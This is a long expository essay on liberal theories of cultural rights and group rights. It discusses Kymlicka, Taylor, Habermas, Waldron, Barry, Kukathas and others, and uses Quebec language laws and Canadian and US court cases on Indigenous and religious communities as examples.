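In *Liberalism and the right to culture*, the Israeli philosophers Margalit and Halbertal (1994) start from the individual, as Kymlicka does, but they hold that people have a right to their own culture, not just to one that offers good options. They had Israeli Arabs and ultra-Orthodox Jews in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Culture* quotes their account of how completely ultra-Orthodox culture shapes its members' lives, from their work, marriages, cooking, clothes and festivals to the qualities by which they judge themselves and others. In Margalit and Halbertal's view, such a culture secures its members' "personality identity", their sense of who they are.

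If a culture matters because it gives people choices, one that allows very few has a weak claim to support. But a strict religious community may have as good a claim as a liberal one if culture matters because it makes people who they are. Its claim may even be better, since its members' whole lives depend on it. Margalit and Halbertal accept this, and would have a liberal state protect groups that disregard their own members' individual rights. Taylor would not go that far, because he thinks fundamental liberties must never be infringed.

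The Ottoman Empire's millet system gives some idea of how protecting a culture can harm members who dissent. Halbertal's *Autonomy, Toleration, and Group Rights*, a reply to Kymlicka, recounts Kymlicka's use of this example. The empire's Muslim rulers let Greek Orthodox Christians, Jews and Armenians run their own religious affairs. Each community could legally impose its way of life on its members, and none tolerated dissent. A devout Armenian might have been secure in his identity under this system, but his son would have had no legal protection if he doubted the faith.

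A son who wants to question the culture that gives his father's life its structure is a problem for any argument from identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes critics' complaint that accounts of all-encompassing cultures assume members value the same practices equally, when they usually disagree even about which practices are central. A state that tries to protect "the" culture will probably protect the version its leaders prefer.

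In *Collective Rights in Multination States* (2003), Michel Seymour, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, rejects what he calls ethical individualism, which includes the claims that only individuals are ultimate sources of moral worth and that their autonomy is the most fundamental liberal value. He thinks liberals find these claims obvious because they imagine a state that contains only one nation. In such a state, the nation already has everything it needs, and the only groups that make demands are interest groups, which are collections of individuals. In Canada or Belgium, where several nations share a state, peoples make demands as well. Seymour would treat peoples and individuals as equally fundamental, so that neither automatically overrides the other.

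Seymour uses Quebec's language laws to criticize Kymlicka's account. He says the laws are both external protections against outsiders and internal restrictions on members. He argues that Kymlicka can accept the restrictions only as a means of protection against outsiders, but most countries require a common public language whether or not anyone threatens it, and most of their citizens think this is reasonable. Seymour also doubts that individual rights can explain why immigrants should adopt the language of the society they join. Kymlicka holds that emigrants have waived their claim to their own culture. Seymour replies that most immigrants are willing to integrate but still want to keep their own language, so if we count only individuals, their claim looks as good as that of the people already there. He thinks the receiving society's stronger claim must come from a right it holds as a people.

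Seymour is persuasive about the laws, but much less so about what gives peoples their rights. He says that cultural diversity helps the human species survive, and that the survival of the species is good in itself. He offers no evidence for the first claim. Even if it is true, the species could presumably survive with slightly less diversity, so the argument supports keeping many cultures but not any particular one. It is also an odd defence of Quebec's French, since people would still speak French in France. And it would make a people's right depend on how useful its culture was to everyone else, which is probably not what Seymour wants and certainly not why Hélène's neighbour cares about French.

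### Conserving a culture like a species

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied to Taylor in *Multiculturalism* (1994), which reprints Taylor's essay with several responses. He argues that we protect ways of life for the sake of the people who live them, and that this is unlike protecting a species. A conservation agency can save a rare frog by fencing off its pond, but a culture continues only if people who grow up in it find it convincing enough to carry on. The state can make this possible, but guaranteeing it would take away the freedom to accept or reject the culture, which people need to make it their own. Habermas adds that cultures usually last by changing. The urban culture of the nineteenth century preserved some of its features only by transforming itself, and even a majority culture whose members consider it secure stays alive by revising its traditions and borrowing from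 others.

Habermas still leaves room for language laws. He accepts that citizens inevitably express a view of who they are when they choose an official language or a school curriculum, and that they may write a shared idea of the good into their laws so long as they don't privilege one way of life at the expense of others. He also thinks that people are autonomous only if they can see themselves as having written the laws they live under. Luc and Hélène can perhaps see themselves that way, since they vote in Quebec elections, but Camille can't yet.

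Taylor's best answer is that a government can pursue a culture's survival without guaranteeing it. A French school teaches a child to speak French, and she can decide as an adult whether to use it. Schooling in French may even make the choice Habermas wants people to have, to accept or reject their culture, more real. An adult in Montreal who went to French schools can learn English fairly easily because it is all around her, but one whose family gave up French two generations ago would need years of study to take it up again. This argument is strong for the children of newcomers, who might otherwise never learn French well, but weaker for Camille, who speaks French at home and would keep it whichever school she attended, though her own children might not.

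The answer requires Taylor to give up the aim he ascribes to survival policies, which is to keep a culture distinct "not just now but forever". No policy that leaves adults free to leave the culture can ensure that. In *Cultural Success*, Patten sets out a more modest position. People's wish to see their culture succeed can be the reason for giving them cultural rights, but these are rights to assistance, accommodation and recognition, which give the culture only a fair opportunity. Taylor could accept this and still disagree with Kymlicka about why the opportunity matters and whether citizens may use it to make demands of each other's children.

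In the same volume, the American political theorist Michael Walzer accepts that Taylor's kind of liberalism is permissible but would not choose it for the United States. He says that most immigrants went there prepared to take cultural risks, and that a government that treated all its minorities as endangered species would have to curtail individual rights far more than Quebec does. If he is right, survival as a public goal suits a nation with its own territory and institutions better than a country of many scattered groups. Quebec fits both descriptions, because its French-speaking majority also governs allophones whose languages are under pressure, and most of them can't ask the province for the same protection.

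### Raising children to carry it on

K. Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who also contributed to *Multiculturalism*, agrees with Taylor that governments may pursue collective goals, but he has doubts about cultural survival as one of them. He notes that people who want French Canadian culture to survive want their own descendants to carry it on. They would not be satisfied if Canada paid unrelated people to maintain it on a South Pacific island. The goal is therefore a plan for particular people who have had no say in it. Appiah compares this to parents pressing a daughter into an arranged marriage, as happens to some women of Indian origin in Britain. Liberals side with the daughter because they care about her autonomy, and Appiah thinks they should take the same view when one generation tries to impose a way of life on the next.

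The comparison with forced marriage overstates what a school rule does. A forced marriage binds an adult, perhaps for life, while Camille will leave school at sixteen or seventeen and can then live in whatever language she likes. Most of the best reply comes from Appiah himself. He says that children don't begin with values of their own, and that no ready-made self would emerge if family and school stopped interfering. Adults have to help children become somebody, and can only do so according to the adults' own values. If this were incompatible with respect for autonomy, every liberal society would die out in a generation. The English school at the end of the street would shape Camille as thoroughly as the French one, and both would have to start teaching her before she could choose a language.

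Every school system shapes children, so the objection has to be about the purpose. A teacher who shows Camille how to read does it mainly for Camille. A legislature that puts her in a French school so that there will be French speakers in 2100 is also using her education for something else. Taylor's defenders can reply that schools always serve more than one purpose, such as producing the next generation's nurses and taxpayers, and that this doesn't wrong the pupils if the schooling is good for them. That seems right, but it means the policy has to be defensible from Camille's point of view too. She has little to complain of if the French school gives her about as good a start as the English one would, including enough English to work in, but the survival of French is a poor reason for leaving her much worse off.

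The reply also gets weaker as children grow older, and has little force by the time they choose a CEGEP. Appiah thinks that children gradually acquire identities of their own, and that the state should then protect their autonomy, even against their parents and communities.

### Which liberties are fundamental

Taylor's position depends on keeping fundamental liberties safe, but his list of them ends with "and so on". He describes them as the rights that liberals have recognised from the very beginning of their tradition. How long liberals have recognised a right is a poor test of whether it is fundamental, because early liberals mostly saw nothing wrong with denying women the vote. Taylor himself notes that protection against discrimination became central to American constitutional law only after the Civil War. A legislature using this test alone could treat women's equality as a lesser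 privilege and restrict it for the sake of cultural survival. Taylor would surely object, but he couldn't use this test to justify his objection.

It would be better to ask what each freedom does for the person who has it. Free speech is fundamental partly because people need it to question their government, including its language policy. By this standard, the language of a placard against the sign law matters much more than the language of a sign that says "Shoes", especially to a protester who can't write French. But much of Taylor's essay is about the harm people suffer when those around them refuse to recognise who they are. A shopkeeper whose government makes him take down a sign in his own language might reasonably feel that he has suffered this harm.

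Canadian law lets legislatures override freedoms that Taylor says no government should ever infringe, including free speech and religion. When the Supreme Court of Canada struck down Quebec's ban on languages other than French on commercial signs, Quebec restored it through the Canadian Charter's override clause, which lets a legislature shield a law from certain rights for renewable five-year periods. Seymour, like Taylor, needs a list of freedoms that a people may never give up for its survival. He is right that the law already limits most rights, as when it punishes hate speech, but his test that restrictions must be "reasonable" doesn't settle which freedoms belong on the list. A government that badly wants French to survive will be tempted to class any inconvenient freedom as a mere privilege, so the list has to rest on reasons that someone with no stake in French could accept.

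## The case for letting cultures change or end as people choose

Someone with no stake in French may also wonder why a government should try to preserve it at all. Jeremy Waldron, Brian Barry and Michael Blake give different reasons to doubt that it should, at least when people are leaving the language freely, so a defender of language laws has to answer all three.

### Options from many cultures

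Waldron (1992), in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*, takes his picture of the modern self from the novelist Salman Rushdie, who celebrated mixture and impurity in defending *The Satanic Verses*. Ashcroft (2013), in *Culture, Context and Equality*, recounts Waldron's more everyday example of an Irish-American who eats Chinese food and reads her child the Grimms' fairy tales. The food and the stories come from different traditions, neither of them her ancestors'.

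Waldron uses people who draw on several cultures to challenge a step in Kymlicka's argument. He agrees that options have meaning for us only against some cultural background, but this doesn't mean they all need the same one. If people can build a good life from fragments of several cultures, nobody needs one intact culture in order to choose, though many people want one. Waldron would treat that desire much as liberals treat religion, in that the state should leave people free to pursue it but owes them no special help.

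Kymlicka answered that the Irish-American does live in one culture. The Grimms' tales reached her because publishers translated them and sold them widely in English, and so they became part of the culture of English-speaking America. Ashcroft objects that this reply confuses two senses of "available". A way of life is available if our society has a place for people who live that way, as it has for plumbers, whereas a story is available if we have merely heard it. If hearing a story makes it part of our culture, then each of us has a private culture consisting of whatever we know, and there is no shared one for a government to protect. If it doesn't, then people do draw on cultures other than their own, as Waldron said.

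In *Rethinking Culture* (2011), the political theorist Alan Patten suggests a narrower version of Kymlicka's claim that avoids this dilemma. On his reading, a societal culture gives people the general skills, above all literacy in a widely used language, that they need before they can train for anything more specific. Someone who grows up in French in Quebec can become a plumber, join any of several religions or go to the theatre without learning English. Someone raised only in Italian-speaking institutions in the United States would have far fewer options. The options can come from anywhere, so long as people know a language that gives access to enough of them.

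This supports the claim of Hélène's elderly neighbour to services in French. It gives little support to the view that Camille needs French schooling to be free, because she could learn the same general skills in English. Waldron seems to be right on that point.

### Keeping a custom alive on purpose

Waldron also argues that artificial preservation damages a culture. A culture is partly a way of coping with circumstances, and its members adjust it when those circumstances change. Officials who set out to protect it must decide which version to protect, and they will be tempted to pick the one that existed at some favoured moment and hold people to it. Habermas made a related point against Taylor. In a later chapter, *Tribalism and the Myth of the Framework*, Waldron takes up the philosopher Karl Popper's charge that attempts to revive tribal solidarity are futile and inauthentic. People who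 know how others live have already begun to look critically at their own customs, and they can't go back to following them without question.

In a hypothetical fishing village, crews once asked a priest to bless their boats because they were afraid of drowning. Their grandchildren don't believe in blessings, but they hold the ceremony every spring because a heritage board pays for it. They say the same words over the same kind of boat, but it would be odd to say the board has saved the custom when it has only paid for a performance of it.

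The argument works much better for ceremonies than for languages. Speaking French does not require any particular belief, and people who learned it for a dull reason can still joke and quarrel in it. A French school also does not keep the language as it was in 1977, because its pupils will invent slang.

Even for ceremonies, Waldron may be too quick to call deliberate preservation inauthentic. In *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation*, Jeffers (2015) defends people who keep up a practice so that their group will continue, and thinks they often deserve praise for it. People whose government spent decades telling them their ceremonies were worthless have a sincere reason to hold them, one that their great-grandparents lacked. Jeffers thinks preservation can even be a duty when it is part of resisting colonialism and racism. But people can have such a duty without a legislature having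 the right to enforce it.

### Equal rights and nothing more

The British political philosopher Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), argues that justice requires equal individual rights and that cultural minorities are not entitled to special rights. Everyone should have the same freedom to speak, worship, publish and associate. People will use these freedoms differently, so some groups will grow and others will shrink. Barry thinks a culture is not the kind of thing that can have rights. A community that shares a language may have a valid claim, but only because its members have legitimate interests.

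Barry relies on a distinction between lacking an opportunity and declining to use it. A woman who can't drive because of a physical disability lacks an opportunity that other people have, while a woman who won't drive because her religion forbids it has the opportunity and turns it down. He thinks it is a mistake to treat the second woman's beliefs as a disability for which society should compensate her.

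Barry's approach suggests treating a dwindling culture much like a dwindling church. Suppose a town has two congregations, one thriving and the other down to nine elderly members. The town owes both of them freedom of worship, but it hasn't wronged the smaller one by failing to find it new members. Barry's view also protects people whom a minority's leaders would prefer to control. A daughter who wants to leave the church and a son who wants to stay have the same rights, and no official has to decide which of them represents the culture.

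Equal rights for adults don't settle who should choose for a child. Barry thinks the public has a stake in education that can outweigh what parents want, so he would not let Luc and Hélène decide for Camille simply because they are her parents. But he would expect the government to base its case on her interests and those of her fellow citizens, and he would not count a culture's survival as an additional interest.

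### When a language's death is a wrong

Campaigners for endangered languages tend to see the death of any language as something to prevent. In *Let them die*, a polemic in Prospect, the writer Kenan Malik quotes the anthropologist Daniel Nettle and the linguist Suzanne Romaine, who hold that every people has a right to preserve its language and pass it on to its children. Malik thinks such campaigners have more in common with reactionaries than with the liberals they take themselves to be.

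Blake (2003) argues in *Language Death and Liberal Politics* that a language's death is a wrong only when injustice caused it. Two languages could lose their last speakers in the same year for different reasons. One might decline over a century as its speakers move to towns, find good work and marry people who speak other languages. The other might die because the government took its speakers' children from their families and put them in residential schools, as some states have done. A linguist might regret both losses equally, but only the second community would have been wronged.

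Real cases often combine coercion and choice. Suppose teachers hit a girl called Marta whenever she spoke her parents' language. To spare her son the same treatment, she later raised him in the national language. He then raised his daughter in it because it was the only language he spoke well. The beatings stopped fifty years ago, and Marta's granddaughter, who is content, intends to speak the national language to her own children. She is choosing freely, but she has fewer options because of what the teachers did.

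The claim that any coercion in a language's past taints every later shift away from it would apply to almost every language, and would treat many as both harmed by coercion and spread by it. French speakers in Quebec, for example, have a grievance about the dominance of English, while Indigenous peoples have one about the arrival of French.

How much of the loss the teachers caused depends on whether the shift would have happened anyway, and usually nobody can answer that with confidence. Marta's village might have changed languages when the railway came, or it might have become bilingual and stayed that way. The most a historian can do is compare it with similar villages where nobody punished the children, but those villages will also differ in other ways.

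Someone deciding what to do now in their own family might prefer a simpler test, which is whether the old injustice still makes the choice worse than it should be.

 

A person's decision to give up their community's language is tainted if they had no lessons or books in it and were left with a lasting sense that it was shameful. Government efforts to repair these things do more to remove the taint than the passing of time. Once a generation has had good teachers and a fair chance to use the language at work, any further decline is much more plausibly the community's own choice.

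The burden of remedying an injustice also has to fall on those responsible for it. The government that employed the teachers owes Marta's family something, and it can make amends by providing free classes, broadcasting and schools. It can't do so by compelling the granddaughter to speak the language, because she is one of the people it owes. If a soldier burned down her great-grandfather's house, she might be entitled to a new house, but nobody could order her to live in it. Past injustice therefore strongly justifies supporting a culture but only weakly justifies limiting its members' choices.

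Patten discusses a case that John Terborgh, an American ecologist, described in 2002. Misael, a member of the Machiguenga people of the Peruvian Amazon, was legendary for his skill with a bow and arrow. He moved his family from their remote village to Boca Manu, a river port where people of many origins live together and speak Spanish. His skill was of little use there, and he took menial jobs and put up with second-class status. He moved because the missionary-run village school was poor and the school in town offered his children a better life.

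Patten finds no suggestion in Terborgh's account that poverty or oppression drove Misael out, though he allows that background conditions might make the choice less than genuine. Rubber companies, missionaries and the Peruvian state had all affected the Machiguenga before Misael was born, but that history alone doesn't show that an old wrong caused his move. The bad school matters more, because if Peru owes all its children a decent education, Misael should not have had to choose between his children's schooling and their upbringing among Machiguenga. By Blake's standard, the loss would then be at least partly a wrong, caused by present neglect. The remedy would be a good school in the village. If Misael still preferred the town, nobody would have a complaint against him. One family's story can't show how many other families would have stayed.

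### What has to continue

Terborgh concluded that Misael's children were losing their culture, and that it might disappear within a generation or two. Yu and Shepard replied that he was treating the culture as static, like a species, when the Machiguenga had been changing throughout their history. Terborgh answered that the earlier changes had been gradual and this one was fundamental. People need to know what would count as losing a culture before they can decide whether to save it.

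Scheffler (2009) answers those who want to preserve cultures by arguing, in *Immigration and the significance of culture*, that cultures last by changing. He concludes that people need the ordinary liberal freedoms to adapt their cultures, and that justice doesn't require special cultural rights as well. In *Cultural Success*, Patten accepts that adaptation is often essential but doubts that individual freedoms are always enough. Sometimes a group can adapt only by acting together through public institutions. French-speaking doctors may be free to teach in French, for example, but they can't found a public medical school on their own.

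In an account he carried over into his book *Equal Recognition* (2014), Patten argues that people share a culture to the extent that the same institutions and practices have formed them, distinct from those that formed outsiders. The culture continues as long as its existing members control how newcomers, whether children or immigrants, are brought into it. It doesn't have to keep any particular belief or custom. On this account, Quebec's culture survived the Quiet Revolution because French-speaking Quebecers had raised the generation that overturned so much, and that generation went on to raise the next.

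A later culture can continue an earlier one without being identical to it. The French and French-Canadian cultures of 1800 both continued the French culture of 1600, but they differed from each other, so they could not both have been identical to it. A culture, like a species, can therefore have two successors.

Patten also considers but rejects the idea that a culture continues when its members choose the changes and disappears when outsiders impose them. He rejects it because of cases like Misael's. If enough Machiguenga families move to towns where other people run the schools, workplaces and media, they will have ended their culture by their own choices.

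The political theorist William James Booth called this account question-begging, a charge Patten rejects in *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values* (2013). The account at least appears circular, because we must already know who counts as a Quebecer to find out whether Quebecers control their schools. We can avoid this circularity by tracing who formed today's teachers, and who formed those people in turn. But somebody still has to decide how separate a chain of formation must be before it counts as a culture, and Patten grants that the answer depends partly on why we are asking.

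His account has the awkward consequence that a culture could survive without its language. He counts a group as controlling a school if its members hold most of the important posts, or if a significant number of the pupils come from its families. If French-speaking families moved into Quebec's English schools in large numbers, they might come to control those schools in this sense, and a recognisably Quebec culture could continue in English. Something similar happened in Ireland, where most people gave up Irish for English without becoming English themselves. This would not comfort Hélène's neighbour much. Someone who wants to save the language needs reasons that apply to the language itself.

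### A government has to use some language

Barry's comparison with churches does not hold for language because, as Kymlicka argued, a state can manage without an official religion but has to run its schools and offices in some language. Patten adds that governments have often gone much further, using national schools, military service, broadcasting and transport to draw minorities into a single statewide culture. When people give up a minority language under such a government, they have not chosen between languages on fair terms.

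Barry accepted that a state can't be neutral about language in the way it can about religion. He thought this made it more important for everyone to learn the common language, since people who can't speak it are shut out of jobs and political debate. That is a good reason to teach a minority's children the majority's language, but it doesn't justify stopping teaching them their own.

In *Equal Recognition*, Patten argues that a state can still be neutral in another sense, by giving each language comparable help rather than helping none. If it runs schools and clinics in the majority's language, it should do something similar for the minority, allowing for the difference in numbers. The principle has practical limits, since a city whose residents speak a hundred languages can't run a full school system in each. Where it does apply, it justifies publicly funding minority schools and services,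 but not making anyone use them. If parents have a good minority-language school nearby, on equal terms, and still choose the majority-language one, they can't blame state favouritism for the result.

Every state limits the languages in which it will educate children. A couple in Lyon have no general right to a public school that teaches in English, and few people think that France wrongs them. A defender of Quebec's school rule could argue that if Ontario may make English the usual language of its schools, Quebec may do the same with French. This is a fair reply to the claim that compulsory schooling in a common language is illiberal in itself. It justifies requiring allophone children to learn French, and it would justify compulsory French lessons for Camille at an English school. But it rests on the need for people who share a government and an economy to understand one another, and Camille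 already speaks French. Since the province runs English schools for other children, it needs a further reason to keep her out of one, such as the effect that many choices like her parents' would have on the future of French.

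## The case for letting groups restrict members who are free to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks governments should not try to shape or preserve cultures at all, so he would probably tell Quebec to stop looking for such a reason. But if Luc and Hélène belonged to a strict religious community that expelled anyone who sent a child to an English school, he would let the community expel them. He set out this view in *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and developed it in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003).

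### Freedom of association

Kukathas starts from the fact that people disagree about how to live. Many liberals, including Kymlicka, want everyone to be able to examine their way of life and change it. Kukathas points out that many communities don't prize such reflection, and he doubts it matters so much even in those that do. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*, quotes his remark that much of what we cherish most comes from whim or accident rather than careful thought.

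A government that promoted self-examination would therefore be taking sides. Kukathas thinks it should uphold only mutual toleration and freedom of association. People may form any group and accept any authority within it, so a group needs no special right to govern its members. But anyone who is free to join others is also free to leave them. Kukathas calls this freedom to leave the individual's only fundamental right, and says that all other rights either derive from it or come from the community. He pictures a free society as an archipelago, where each community is an island with its own authorities.

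He also distrusts group rights because a group's members don't all want the same things, and the group itself can change. He argued in 1992 that cultural groups form and change partly in response to the laws around them, and that giving a group a right may mainly strengthen its leaders, whose interests often differ from those of ordinary members.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Multiculturalism* quotes a list of practices that Kukathas was prepared to tolerate in communities in 2003, including leaving children illiterate, enforcing arranged marriages, refusing conventional medical care, and inflicting cruel and unusual punishment. In the 1990s he had said that groups must respect the liberal ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Leslie Green, a legal philosopher, objected in *Rights of Exit* (1998) that nothing in Kukathas's argument supported this limit, and by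 2003 Kukathas seems to have dropped it.

Kukathas doesn't recommend such communities, but he fears giving anyone the power to decide which ways of life to suppress. Governments have used that power badly. Many officials who put Indigenous children in residential schools thought they were rescuing them. This is a serious argument against giving officials wide discretion, but a much weaker one against a few fixed rules that courts can apply to everyone, such as a ban on beating children.

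Kukathas's own principle, that no authority may force people to become members of a community or to remain in it, does rule out some things. In 1988 several Coast Salish men in British Columbia seized David Thomas, held him for days and put him through a spirit-dancing initiation against his will. They argued that they had an Aboriginal right to do this, but in *Thomas v. Norris* (1992) the judge rejected the argument and awarded Thomas damages. Given his principle, Kukathas could agree with the judge.

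### Kymlicka's rule in reverse

Kukathas disagrees with Kymlicka about both external protections and internal restrictions. On Kukathas's view, a community like Dana's could own its land in common and refuse to sell it, as a golf club can, but it could not ask for special legal powers to shield its culture from the surrounding society. It could, however, expel Dana for changing her religion, which Kymlicka would say violates a basic liberty. Kukathas would see no injustice if enough people left that the community dissolved.

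Kymlicka replied in *The Rights of Minority Cultures* (1992) that this arrangement would leave minorities exposed to the majority and individual members exposed to their own group. Kukathas had argued that people can leave a community if there is an open society to enter. Kymlicka answered that a woman whose community had kept her from learning to read or finding out about the outside world would have no substantial freedom to leave, however welcoming that world was.

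Kukathas thinks that people can be free to do something even if they would lose or risk something by doing it, and he has a point. If an employer doubles a manager's salary, quitting will cost her twice as much, but she is as free to quit as before. Some of the losses from leaving a community are like this. A man who leaves his church may miss the singing for the rest of his life, and the better the singing was, the more he will miss it.

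Green accepts that people can freely take large risks, but he thinks this is irrelevant to the question. We don't usually excuse a government that jails its critics on the ground that they could have emigrated. Groups should have more freedom than governments to restrict people only if leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a country that members need no other rights, and often it is not. Moving from Toronto to London may be easier for an engineer than moving to the nearest city is for a woman from a closed religious colony.

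### What leaving costs

Fagan distinguishes three ways a culture can hold a member back. It can forbid what she wants to do, such as marrying an outsider. It can leave her free to do it but make the consequences severe, for example by banishing her. Or she may identify so closely with the community that she would have to become a different person to leave.

Fagan illustrates the last of these with Sawitri Saharso's research on abused wives among Hindustani women in the Netherlands. They had the same legal right to divorce as any other married woman there. But they had generally grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that a woman becomes an adult through marriage. Their parents' families often would not take them back, because of the disgrace. Fagan acknowledges that some of these women did leave, and that most Hindu marriages involve no abuse. He concludes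 that people with the same legal right to leave may differ greatly in their ability to use it. This conclusion is sound even if he exaggerates how far culture can make up a person's identity, because a woman with no money and nowhere else to live cannot leave, however she sees herself.

The feminist political philosopher Susan Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the members with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry earlier and have less say over whom they marry. They are also raised to put their own wishes last. By the time such a girl is legally free to go, she may have two children and no qualifications. Okin also argued that a girl should not have to choose between submitting and losing everyone she loves.

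This inequality also affects women who never think of leaving. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people's complaints can carry more weight when those people might leave. If sons can easily find work in the city and daughters can't, the elders have more reason to keep the sons happy.

In *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, a review of Kukathas's book, Norton (2021) agrees that a liberal society should tolerate illiberal associations, including ones that suppress free speech among their members. But he insists that leaving must be a real option, and that in modern Western countries everyone must at least have an education. That is a large concession, since schooling is what many closed communities most want to control. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after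 the eighth grade, usually at about fourteen. Those children could read and do arithmetic but had little preparation for most work outside farming and trades.

Courts can remedy financial loss more easily than grief or self-doubt. Hutterites belong to a Christian movement whose farming colonies own everything in common. They work without wages and have no savings of their own. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), two men whom a Manitoba colony had expelled for joining another church asked for a share of its assets, which they had spent years helping to build up. The Supreme Court of Canada refused. The men had signed articles under which all property belonged to the colony and nobody who left or was expelled could take any. The majority also thought that the colony's farming was part of its religious life, so the court could not treat the farm as an ordinary business partnership.

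Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented. He reasoned that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that no church can make rules that deny its members this freedom. A Hutterite could hardly change his religion if it meant losing his home, his work and everything he had helped to earn. Kymlicka has sided with this view. Halley reports in *Culture Constrains* that Kymlicka concluded that the Hutterites' common property conflicts with individual autonomy.

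Kukathas's principles support the majority, which had a strong case against dividing the farm. A few departures could have bankrupted the colony and ended the way of life of the remaining members, who had wronged no one. But Pigeon was right that men in this position have little real freedom to follow their consciences. A fixed payment to each person who left, enough for a year's rent and some training, would address much of his concern without dividing the land.

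### Members who want to stay

A right to leave is of little use to someone who wants her group to treat her as a full member. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a self-governing tribe in New Mexico, and married a Navajo man. Under a 1939 rule, the Pueblo admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Her children grew up on the reservation and spoke Tewa, the Pueblo's language, but they could not vote in the Pueblo's elections, and they had no right to inherit her home or to stay on the reservation after she died.

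Martinez and her daughter Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act, a 1968 statute that many tribes had opposed. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the United States Supreme Court ruled against them without deciding whether the rule was discriminatory. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for the majority that the statute required tribes to give people the equal protection of their laws, but the only federal court remedy it expressly provided was review of detentions. The Court declined to allow other lawsuits because they would interfere with tribal self-government. Martinez would have to take her complaint to the Pueblo's own institutions. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that this could mean seeking redress from the same body that had violated her rights.

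One argument for the majority's caution comes from Spinner-Halev. As *Multiculturalism* describes his position, a state that has oppressed a people can't simply force it to stop discriminating against women, unless the group's practices cause serious physical harm. But whether the ruling was right depends on who should have authority over the Pueblo, not on whether Audrey Martinez could have left it.

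Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman who grew up on the Tobique reserve in New Brunswick, lost her legal status as an Indian in 1970 when she married a non-Indian man. An Indian man who married a non-Indian woman kept his status. After her marriage ended, Lovelace wanted to return to the reserve but had no right to live there, so she complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors states' compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

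In *Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the Committee would not rule on Lovelace's original loss of status, which happened in 1970, before the Covenant bound Canada, so it considered the continuing effects. The Covenant forbids states to deny members of a minority the right to enjoy their culture with other members. The Committee reasoned that someone who had grown up on a reserve, kept her ties to it and wanted to maintain them would normally belong to the minority, whatever her legal status. Lovelace could not live in a Maliseet community anywhere else. Canada could restrict residence to protect the reserve's resources and its people's identity, but excluding her was neither reasonable nor necessary for that purpose, so the Committee found that Canada had violated her right.

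Parliament, not the Maliseet, had made the rule that kept Lovelace out. When Parliament changed the law in 1985, some First Nations resisted the return of women who had lost their status, and the Sawridge band in Alberta fought it in court for years. Green notes that a case reported in 1995 included evidence that Europeans had imposed descent through the male line and that membership had once been more fluid. So a rule that leaders defend as tradition may have come from the government.

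In an earlier essay on internal minorities, Green asked why the reasons for protecting a minority from the majority should not also justify protecting weaker people inside the minority. A council that is powerless in Ottawa may be very powerful on its own reserve. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that scholars have treated state intervention and exit as the only two options because they have ignored how the state helps make women and girls vulnerable. Lovelace's case fits this argument, because Canada could repeal its own law instead of overruling the Maliseet or telling her to live elsewhere.

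In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar proposed another option, dividing authority between the group and the state so that neither controls every aspect of a dispute. In a divorce, for example, a religious court might decide whether the couple were still married, while a civil court divided their property. If one authority failed to give a member a proper remedy, she could turn to the other at points agreed in advance. Shachar hoped that group leaders would reform their rules to avoid losing members' cases to the state. In the Santa Clara case, her approach might let the Pueblo decide who was a member and an outside tribunal decide whether Audrey could stay in her mother's house.

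This would have helped the Martinez family more than a right to leave, without requiring them to give up the community. But land is often what an Indigenous nation most needs to keep out of outsiders' control. A member also has to be willing to use the other court, and a wife whose family would disown her for seeking a divorce might well be disowned for suing over the house.

### A First Nation's residency rule

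The Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation governs itself from Old Crow, a Yukon village about 800 kilometres north of Whitehorse, the territorial capital. Its constitution requires the chief and councillors to live on its settlement land or move there within 14 days of their election. Cindy Dickson, a citizen of the First Nation who lived in Whitehorse, wanted to run for council. Windspeaker's *A mixed bag of opinion from Supreme Court justices* reports that Old Crow has no all-season road and that her son needed medical care he could not get there. She argued that the rule violated her right to equality under section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

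In *Dickson v. Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the rule. Six of the seven judges agreed that the Charter applied to the First Nation. According to Mondaq's *A new framework for section 25 of the Charter*, the majority's main reasons were that the council is elected, can levy taxes and makes laws that bind people on its land. If the council is a government in this sense, Green's comparison applies to it directly, and it can no more answer a complaint by pointing out that citizens may leave than Canada can.

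The majority relied instead on section 25, under which courts must not interpret Charter rights so as to take away from the Aboriginal, treaty "or other rights or freedoms" of Indigenous peoples. Koshan, Hamilton and Watson Hamilton (2025), in *The Dissent in Dickson v Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation*, set out the test that Justices Nicholas Kasirer and Mahmud Jamal wrote for the majority:

1. The person challenging the rule must show that, on its face, it breaches an individual Charter right.
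2. The First Nation must show that section 25 covers the right it is exercising. If it relies on an "other" right, it must prove that the right exists and that it protects "Indigenous difference", meaning interests connected with a people's distinct culture, its prior occupation of the land, its prior sovereignty or its part in making treaties.
3. The First Nation must also show that the two rights conflict irreconcilably. If they do, the collective right prevails.
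4. The court must then consider any limits on the collective right, such as the constitution's guarantees of equality between men and women.

Dickson succeeded at the first step. Indigenous people who live away from their communities often face disadvantages, and the rule pushed her further from a government that still had authority over her. But the majority found that the First Nation had a right to decide who could sit on its council, and that it used this right to protect Indigenous difference. Leaders who live on the land stay connected to it and in daily contact with the community. The rule also helps the First Nation resist outside forces that draw citizens away. The majority concluded that it could not give effect to Dickson's right without undermining these interests.

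Kymlicka's distinction is hard to apply to this reasoning. The rule restricts a member, but the judges upheld it partly because it guards against outside pressure. They also declined to treat a member's challenge differently from an outsider's.

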